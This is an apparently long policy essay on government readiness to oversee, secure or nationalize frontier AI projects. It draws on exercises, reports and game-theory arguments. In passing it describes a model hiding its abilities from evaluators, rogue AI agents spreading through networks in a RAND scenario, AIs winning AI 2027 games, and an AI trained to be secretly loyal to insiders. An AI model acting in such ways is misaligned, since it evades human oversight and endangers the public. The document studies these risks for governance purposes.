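### Does a partnership already exist?

There is a good case that these events support the assumption that governments will partner closely with AI developers. If the reports are right, three leading developers took an alarming discovery to an intelligence agency, kept it secret for months, and stopped the work when the government asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that officials helped decide what the public would be told. Clayton called this kind of cooperation essential to national security.

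In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. By October, the company was reportedly holding back research at the request of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Such cooperation despite a lawsuit between the two sides suggests that their relationship is more than a formality.

Parts of the episode also resemble the forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a developer shows officials a model with dangerous hacking skills in February 2027, and its researchers need clearances by May. The real government heard about the cryptography work in 2026 and was considering clearances by December. Aschenbrenner expected fear of Chinese spying to lead the government to get involved, and that seems to have happened here.

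However, the NSA's job is to break other countries' codes and protect American ones, so it would have wanted to control this discovery even if a university had made it with pencil and paper. Altman made the same distinction on the podcast, calling encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. The NSA's readiness to take charge of code-breaking research is weak evidence that it would take charge of a model for being too capable or misaligned.

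The arrangement also looks improvised. The companies paused in different months. The NSA signed two notices on the same day, and they described the danger differently. In December, reporters still couldn't find out who would enforce the proposed rules.

Two hypothetical discoveries show how narrow it is. In the first, a developer's new model finds a way to break a widely used code. The developer calls the NSA, which has the staff to understand the finding and a strong reason to act, and officials ask the developer to stop. In the second, the developer learns that its new model has been hiding its abilities from evaluators. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor report this to a committee of the board. Some developers have promised to notify the government about dangerous models, but no one in the government has been publicly assigned to decide what happens next. An NSA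 review might catch the problem before release if the reviewers were looking for it, but the company would already be using the model internally. The second discovery is probably more important for superintelligence.

The cryptography episode falls well short of a government-led project as the 2025 forecasting workshop defined it. The government asked the companies to stop research in one field, and they reportedly agreed but continued their other work. Officials acquired some findings, but no one has reported that they acquired a model. This is closer to an informal licensing system than to the joint venture Aschenbrenner predicted.

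A developer could reasonably become more confident that officials will act when a danger falls within an existing agency's job, but it has little reason for more confidence in a plan to move its weights to a protected federal site. VandeHei points out that the laboratories still handle their own security. When intelligence officials worried that China might steal the cryptography work, the government asked the companies to do less of it, and the companies tightened their models' security themselves.

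## How ready states are: exercises, staff and response times

The NSA could act on the cryptography findings because it already employed people who understood them. Guarding a superintelligence, or deciding whether a company may keep training one, would take more than one well-informed agency. Six things that outsiders can at least partly observe would show whether a government was ready:

1. Legal authority: a law that lets officials take the step even if the developer objects.
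2. Technical staff: enough employees who can examine a frontier model without relying on the developer's account of it.
3. Secure computing: somewhere to store and run the model that a foreign intelligence service can't break into.
4. A written plan: a document that names the trigger, the agency in charge and the first steps.
5. A tested chain of command: officials who know who decides, and who have practiced deciding.
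6. Speed: the ability to do all this before the model is stolen, released or out of control.

### Scores for the United States

In the table, 0 means no public sign of readiness, 1 means partly ready and 2 means ready. The scores are judgments based on public evidence as of December 2026.

| Item | Score | Public evidence | What secrecy may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 1 | A fair claim to existing weights under the Defense Production Act, but weak grounds for stopping training | Classified legal opinions |
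| Technical staff | 1 | Strong codebreakers and hackers at the NSA; a small CAISI | How many NSA staff test frontier models, and for which dangers |
| Secure computing | 1 | Finished models run on classified networks; no known site for training that could keep out the best state hackers | Capacity at the NSA and the national laboratories |
| Written plan | 0 | Two relevant reports, both due in early 2027 | Contingency plans |
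| Tested chain of command | 0 | Improvised decisions about an Anthropic model in June 2026 | Rehearsals by the officials who would decide |
| Speed | 1 | Days to ban a supplier; months or years to build anything new | How long the secret model reviews take |

A total score of 4 out of 12 would be misleading, because strength in one item rarely makes up for weakness in another. For example, a lawful order to move a model's weights is useless if no building can hold them safely.

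Classified plans could raise any of the scores. However, such a plan helps a developer only if officials have told the developer about it, and a developer that knew of one could say so without giving details.

### Who decides

The zero for chain of command comes mainly from a dispute over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

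Officials intervened over a model that its developer considered ready, which is a good sign that governments can act quickly. The Cairo Review calls the episode the first real test of the emerging system, and describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House apparently making up the procedure as they went along. Afterwards it was still unclear who had the authority to delay or change a release, so a developer with an urgent warning would have had to guess whom to convince.

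The US government already has some legal powers that would help. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points to two sections of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the president survey companies about what they can produce. A quarterly survey of frontier developers could cover models they use only internally, so that officials would learn of a dangerous one before its release. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to settle on capabilities that none of them would release. The attorney general would first have to consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anticompetitive route would work.

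Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would remove one of the legal obstacles to Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown, and it remains in force when most of the act lapses. But it only permits an agreement, so a developer could refuse to join and carry on as before.

### Staff and money

CAISI, the obvious agency to examine models for the civilian government, is small. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. At roughly $250,000 per person, including overhead, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

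METR spent 28 person-weeks at Anthropic on mainly one question. To do as much work within the 30 days that the June executive order allows for vetting, an agency would need about 6.5 people per question, or 26 people to examine one model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. A second developer with a model ready in the same month would bring the total to 52, which is more than a staff of 40. Some tests are much quicker than METR's study, and evaluators can reuse them, but a small agency would still struggle with two difficult models at once.

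The NSA has far more people. In his article on the secret model reviews, VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models to find their weaknesses. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work in the compound around its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Most of them do not test AI models, and the number who do is not public. Expertise in breaking into computers is directly useful for judging whether a model can do the same, but less clearly useful for judging whether a model is deceiving its developers. That requires research done mostly by the companies and a few nonprofits.

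The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect power, water and other essential services. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that it lost about 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, to budget cuts, and that a 75-day shutdown of its parent department then furloughed the remaining staff. CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for critical positions, about a third of the number it lost.

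Public money for studying AI is also scarce. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, supported more than 600 projects in its two-year pilot. By one estimate Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the resource. A government could guard or inspect a model without matching private spending, but it would need much more computing power than the resource provides to continue training the model.

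### Plans on order

In its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study the path toward AGI and propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, one day before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline.

The two reports could raise the score for planning quickly, especially if they assign the same jobs to the same agencies. But the committee mainly covers what the military should do with advanced AI. A department could have an excellent plan for using AGI but no plan for taking custody of a model that its developer no longer trusts.

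Neither group had much existing work to borrow. In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher listed as an open question what a government's emergency response plan for AI should contain.

### Governments in Intelligence Rising

Without a real emergency to study, researchers have simulated one. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies as AI advances toward a level that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

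Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of the 43 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and similar groups. The published breakdown has no category for government agencies, so probably few of the people who played officials had worked as one.

The government teams were usually responding to earlier problems. Some were still dealing with misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while the companies were automating large parts of the workforce or pursuing the most advanced AI in the game. Nationalization and partnerships mostly came toward the end. The US government usually ended up in a partnership in which it offered military protection and the companies kept the final decision on deployment. Government teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

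No team in any of the games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice almost every time. If a government partners with the companies late, and they still control the decision and choose to deploy, the partnership would do little for a plan that relies on the state for caution.

The game's rules produced some of these results. The designers built it so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. Each turn represents two years and allows a team two policy actions, so a president gets about one a year. The real president, by contrast, signed the accord and created the Super Intelligence Force within a week in the autumn of 2026. The facilitators could also make an American team pass an extra check, representing Congress or the courts, before it nationalized anything. That may well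 be realistic, but the rarity of full nationalization in the games then partly reflects the designers' own forecast.

American elections also caused delays. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that US teams often spent their limited actions on winning the next election, and that a change of party could break agreements with other countries. The next presidential election is in November 2028, near the end of the period in which Aschenbrenner expects the government project to start.

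### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are shorter and involve more people with government experience. Ten to sixteen participants, usually playing members of the National Security Council, spend two hours advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

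*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions from 2025 with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls and that are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

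The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might call for mobilizing forces near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both at once, so a mistake in the first few days could have ruined the response that proved necessary.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They lacked a good list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Participants also thought the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan.

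Many of them noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and thought the government might need to partner with the developers to analyze the rogue agents. If a developer planned to hand such a crisis to the government, officials might therefore ask for its engineers' help.

The Two Moonshots scenario is closer to the assumption that governments will step in. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six sessions of the scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

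The players first had to decide whether to believe the company, and they wanted a better way to check such claims. They often favored capital investment and looser energy rules, and considered giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would amount to a partnership meant to speed the company up. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Even a good interagency plan might therefore go unused in such an emergency.

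Other exercises begin with the misuse of AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one exercise in each country for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 people playing cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In their scenario, criminals use a frontier model for cyberattacks, and the officials face this crisis even though a government already backs the model.

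### The AI 2027 games

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session based on the published scenario.

About a dozen people play characters including the US president, the president's chief of staff and the AI. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. The organizers fix the speed of AI progress in advance, and a dice roll determines the AI's values.

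A participant in two later games run by the same team reported opposite results. In one, the rules made the American leadership unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities while the United States behaved as the players expected, and the AIs won easily. That game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to bargain. Two games are weak evidence, but in both the outcome depended on the competence that the organizers had assigned to a government beforehand.

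Games like these can't give the probability that a state will act in time. The designers choose the crisis and the deadline, and volunteers under no real pressure choose the response. Repeating a scenario with new players shows how people react to that scenario, so RAND's 52 sessions are in some ways closer to nine observations than to 52. Every session also starts with officials already in a meeting, which in reality nobody may have called.

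Exercises are more useful for finding points of failure than for predicting events, because researchers can check points of failure outside the game. If four groups in a row ask for a way to shut down particular systems, researchers can check whether the government has one, even if the scenario was unlikely. Girven accordingly describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

### Comparing the clocks

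If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice their 2024–25 pace, as METR estimated in November, then in each month a government takes to prepare, they will improve as much as they did in about two months at the earlier pace. The table applies this to several government processes, with ranges based on 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, which METR also found plausible. The hiring and clearance times are recent federal averages, and hiring and clearing specialists may take longer.

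| Process | Calendar time | Progress at the 2024–25 pace (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary vetting before release | Up to 1 month | 2 months (1–3) |
| Hiring a federal employee | About 3.3 months | 7 months (4–10) |
| Super Intelligence Force report | 120 days | 8 months (5–12) |
| Top-secret clearance | About 8 months | 16 months (10–24) |
| Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 18 months | 36 months (23–54) |

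Hiring someone and then clearing them would take more than 11 months, near the upper end of Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a dangerous swarm of agents. Agencies can sometimes grant interim clearances or borrow people who already have them, so a small first team could be in place much sooner than a staff of 100 researchers.

According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 3.5 months in METR's data for models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, an AI limited to one-hour tasks at the start of the longest wait, 18 months, would be succeeded by one that could complete tasks of about 35 hours. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the figure would be about six hours. At either rate, a testing program designed for the models that existed when Congress voted might be badly out of date on its first day.

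The government can issue a ban or an order within days, but it would have to begin most of the preparation for a handover before anyone is alarmed.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its budget was roughly eight times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor, although Britain is a much smaller country. The institute has tested frontier models since 2023, and it helped develop the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran.

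Ministers set up the UK's AI Security Institute without statutory powers. It tests the models that companies agree to share, and it can't order a company to delay a release. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse some takeovers of AI companies, which could matter if the US government wanted control of Google DeepMind, but it doesn't give the institute a right to see a model.

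Most leading developers are American companies with much of their computing power in the United States, which further limits what Britain can do. Even if the British government were convinced of a danger, it might still have to persuade the US government to act. Britain's most useful contribution to readiness may be people who can tell American officials, independently of the developers, what a model can do.

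### China

China scores higher on legal authority than either. Since 2023 its rules have required security assessments and registration for many AI services offered to the public. The Cairo Review lists other tools, including cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. Officials can therefore influence a developer without owning it or going to court.

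There is reason to doubt that Beijing will take over its AI companies. The Cairo Review calls the idea that it could do so overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". China's developers depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers and open research networks, and a nationalized laboratory might lose its best people, as jhallard expects an American one would. China's 2025 law promoting private business also reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy.

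Some evidence points the other way. Press reports in 2025 described travel restrictions on staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, which resemble the security controls of a state project. In the same year, China announced a state-backed fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies. But that is only about $7 billion a year over the planned 20 years, shared among several industries, compared with $125 billion a year for the private Stargate plan. The fund is therefore too small and too broad to be a Manhattan Project for AGI.

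In the Intelligence Rising games, players treated the Chinese government and its companies almost as a single actor, and found nationalization easier in China than in the United States. These results probably reflect Western expectations of China more than China itself. Most sessions took place in Britain, the United States and other Western countries, none took place in China, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were less comfortable in the Chinese roles.

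Legal power also doesn't make a government ready for superintelligence. China's registration system gives officials a say over AI services offered to the public, but the most dangerous model might be one that a company uses only internally. From outside, it is even harder to tell whether the Chinese government has a plan for that case, or a team able to examine such a model, than whether the US government does.

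This matters for the American forecast too, because Aschenbrenner and others expect rivalry with China to push the United States into its own project. In Two Moonshots, intelligence agencies tell the players that China has started one. If China instead steered its existing companies, there would be no such clear announcement, and American officials could spend months arguing about whether a Chinese project existed.

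## Whether a government project would reduce the risk

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported. The program would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Its stated purpose was "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission did not propose a project that could also slow down, which is what a developer needs if it relies on the state for safety.

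Critics objected that the Commission's nearly 800-page report gave no evidence that China was racing to AGI. Almost two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Commission's supporters could reply that a secret program would leave little public evidence, and that the United States could lose its lead by waiting for proof. But mistaken estimates of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had made them work less cautiously.

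### Guarding one project or several

Security is the best argument for centralizing, and it was Aschenbrenner's main one. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it could use the strongest protection the government has. Belfield says this would involve windowless rooms, no personal devices, limits on foreign travel, and vetting of employees' finances, drug habits and sexual preferences. He doubts that a company would impose all this unless the government required the same of its competitors. Some measures, such as refusing to hire non-citizens, could be illegal discrimination without a government mandate.

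Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most detailed analysis of the question, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper gives three replies to the argument that a single project would be more secure. First, the government could guard several companies, or require them to meet the same security standard. Second, a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. Third, a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies would.

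Forethought therefore thinks centralizing is more likely to keep the model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has both the skill to attack a well-guarded project and the strongest reason to try. Centralizing also makes the work easier to destroy in a single attack, as Katzke and Futerman point out.

These replies weaken the argument that there should be one project because the government should guard the weights, but not the case for federal security help, which RAND thinks may be indispensable.

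### Ending the race at home

Companies that fear losing to competitors have a reason to cut safety work short. A single American project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers to a less careful company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* counts this as a key advantage and notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

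Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for someone to lose control of an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four American developers and one Chinese developer each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Merging the American developers would leave two projects and cut the chance to 10%. But if the merger provoked a sharper race with China that raised each remaining project's risk from 5% to 12%, the total would return to 23%. Merging would also reduce the risk less if the developers use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes.

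Forethought expects a smaller benefit for other reasons. Teams inside one project can race each other, regulation could restrain separate companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies examine their competitors' models for flaws and publish safety research to look responsible.

Forethought's comparison is weakest on regulation, because it set a single project against several well-regulated ones, and by December 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills that would regulate them. Forethought acknowledged in 2024 that good regulation might not be achievable. It also observed that both options depend on the same government doing its job well, so Congress being too divided to pass a testing law is not a reason to give that government a much harder task.

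### Spending the lead on safety

Supporters of a government project hope it would get far enough ahead of China to pause at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Pooling the chips of all the American companies could speed up early progress and lengthen the lead, which might allow the country to slow down later.

Forethought thinks this could easily fail. China might centralize too, and do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a longer lead, stopping would also be politically harder for a project that Congress had created to beat China. Officials who had promised a race, in terms like the Commission's, would have to explain why they were pausing.

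### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that anyone who accepts the reasons for racing should refuse to race. They take two premises from the race's supporters:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, big enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and put their own survival first.

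Coming second would be tolerable if the first premise were false, and there would be no reason to expect China to race if the second were false. But if both are true, three dangers follow.

The first risk is war, because a rival that understood the project would see it as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then they would not be racing to build it. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is nearly impossible because of the construction and electricity required. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the American lead would be too small for the United States to slow down for safety.

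Loss of control is also more likely under these premises. To gain a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI, an AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave less time to work out how to control it. Finally, whoever commanded a system that could overwhelm foreign armies could also use it against opponents at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first. It swaps the two unequal results because, in the order they print them, holding back would be the best choice in every case, which contradicts their text.

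| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections and satellite monitoring could sustain an agreement.

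But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. They give a country that holds back alone a payoff of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it gets in a race. A government that feared domination above everything, as their second premise says, might rate holding back alone at −20. The United States would then need to be 72% confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. And if winning alone were worth 12, more than mutual restraint, the United States would race even if it were certain that China would not.

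So the conclusion rests on the claim that even the winner would be worse off than if nobody had raced. That is true only if loss of control, war or tyranny at home is a serious enough risk, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control and American institutions will survive it can accept both premises and still want to race.

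*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but one of its examples shows how much trust would be needed. If the United States saw a 10% chance of losing control by building superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build it otherwise, the United States would build it. An agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change that decision, and whether that is achievable is disputed.

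### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also reject the Commission's proposal, but they do not trust voluntary restraint. They think a moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. In their view, sabotage would stop a race instead.

They assume that a superintelligent AI in one country threatens every other country, whether its makers keep or lose control of it. They add that a big project is easy to find and damage. A desert compound would be visible from space, and many of the leading researchers the project needed would be Chinese nationals. Spies could corrupt the training data or the weights, and hackers could attack the cooling or the power supply. If that failed, a rival could threaten the data center with missiles. Building underground would take three to five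 times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

They infer from this that any state trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists. In their chart of possible outcomes, the typical result of an American project is extreme escalation, and the worst is human extinction.

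The argument depends on rivals being both able and willing to do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think a state might take that risk, however, if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An attack would then come late, when the project was close to success and its leaders were least willing to stop.

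Although Rendall and colleagues are skeptical about the sabotage, they still oppose the race because the United States might lose it or lose control of what it builds. They want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and together with China.

The argument also applies less specifically to government ownership than it seems to. Chinese officials who feared an American superintelligence would have reason to disable it even if OpenAI owned it, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. A federal project would probably look more threatening because the military would be more closely involved, but announcing a bid for dominance would cause much of the alarm regardless of who ran the data center.

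### Who could stop the people in charge?

Aschenbrenner also makes the democratic argument for a government project, which is that a president has to face voters, courts and Congress, while a chief executive may answer to a board he chose.

The reply is that democratic checks work partly because power is spread out, and a single project would concentrate it. Forethought describes three ways this would happen. Without competitors, there would be fewer people with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be more closely tied to the government than any one of several companies could be. A small group inside the project might even train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, which few outsiders could detect, and then use it to seize power permanently.

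The Pentagon dispute is a recent example. Anthropic could refuse to drop its limit on mass surveillance because it was a separate company and could turn down the contract. Staff of a federal project could resign or protest, but no separate company could refuse the government's terms. Outside evaluators would also have less freedom. METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in November, which would be much harder from inside a classified program.

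Supporters of a government project can fairly answer that power is already concentrated. Belfield counted only four or five companies, along with their partners, at the frontier in 2024, and rising costs could reduce that number. If one company would end up as the only one with superintelligence anyway, a government with courts and elections might be the better owner. Forethought replies that a law could prevent this outcome by requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power.

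Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would "probably" be bad overall, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Its main concern is the danger of a single project concentrating a great deal of power. It also thinks such a project would do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover or improve the chance of beating China, since China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights.

The answer therefore depends on how the danger of misaligned AI compares with the danger of dictatorship. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it notes is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who puts it at 50% might accept a serious risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that could stop development, provided it really would. Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the difference between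 one project and several, so the design deserves close attention.

### Rules for a safer project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether to have a project and asks how to make one less dangerous. Its seven features are:

- fast reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protected channels for dissent
- rules for pausing
- a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers
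- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that tracks China's progress and plans for crises
- a program to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to automate the project's own research.

The rules for pausing are the most specific. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated person, much as any Toyota assembly-line worker can stop the line by pulling a cord. The staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe.

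The board could be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members who need Senate confirmation, no more than three of them from one party. If a supermajority meant four of the five votes, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone. This check would be much weaker if the president could fire members who voted no.

For emergencies, the paper proposes a channel modeled on the system that American agencies built to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A fixed channel would also help with the problem that the Fable 5 dispute exposed, because nobody would have to guess which official to warn.

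The requirements would be very hard to meet. The paper says that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that following its rules would delay AGI until there were scientific breakthroughs. A government that launched a project to beat China would be under strong pressure to drop the requirements. Concentration of power is also outside the paper's scope, apart from a recommendation to prepare for a possible coup by people inside the project. The paper therefore addresses the worry about accidents much better than Forethought's worry about concentration of power.

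### An allied project

Belfield proposes sharing control among countries and companies. He ranks three kinds of project on seven properties he thinks a project should have, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: tests thoroughly before deployment | 3 | 2 | 1 |
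| Non-adversarial: avoids a reckless race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its operators to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he says the field has reached no consensus. Although he is sympathetic to state involvement, he ranks a purely national project, the kind most forecasts describe, below private companies on four of the seven.

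He would start with a pilot. The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and private companies would order the next generation of AI chips together and train one frontier model at an American site with military-grade security. If it went well, they would expand with each new generation, every year or two. Eventually they could draw in the remaining developers by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips. The partners could also share some of their risk assessments with China to reassure it that nobody was planning a surprise attack.

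The benefits depend on allies having real influence. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies consulted and free to leave. Allies have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But a country that left could only withhold help with the next model, because it couldn't take back the current one. The political mood is another obstacle, since the June order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models apparently made no exception for allies.

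Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a broader version that would include more governments, but Forethought published the series as work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

### Security help, veto and command

Most of these arguments concern a project that the government commands. They apply much less to weaker forms of involvement.

| What the state provides | What it could prevent | What it could cause |
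|---|---|---|
| Security help | Theft by foreign states, terrorists and insiders | Slower research, more secrecy, loss of foreign staff |
| A veto | Training or release of a model that fails its tests | Political favoritism, and false confidence if the tests are poor |
| Command | Reckless competition among American developers | A sharper race with China, seizure of power, and errors that no outsider can catch |

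Of the three options, government help with security strikes the best balance because it leaves several companies in place to watch each other and doesn't signal a bid for dominance. However, while Hendrycks and colleagues want much better defenses against theft, they warn that burying data centers to survive a missile strike could alarm rivals, who might think a state was preparing to build superintelligence there.

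A veto can achieve much of what people want from a single project. If every developer needed approval from one body before training a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests, none would gain by skipping the tests. The developers would remain separate, with their own experts who could dispute a bad decision. But the body would need to understand the models, and CAISI probably has too few staff to do that. An administration could also use the veto to punish a company it disliked, which is why Amodei wants legal protection against favoritism.

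Of the three, only command lets a government redirect researchers to safety work or decide how to use a lead. It is also the only one that carries all the dangers raised in this debate. If the project were badly run, there would be no American competitor left to show that it was going wrong.

In practice, these forms of government involvement can overlap. A developer that moves its weights to a federal site for protection may have no way to check how officials use them, in which case its request for security help has also given the government command of the model. Splitting the decryption keys between the company and the government, so that neither could run the model alone, might prevent this, but officials might demand the company's share in an emergency.
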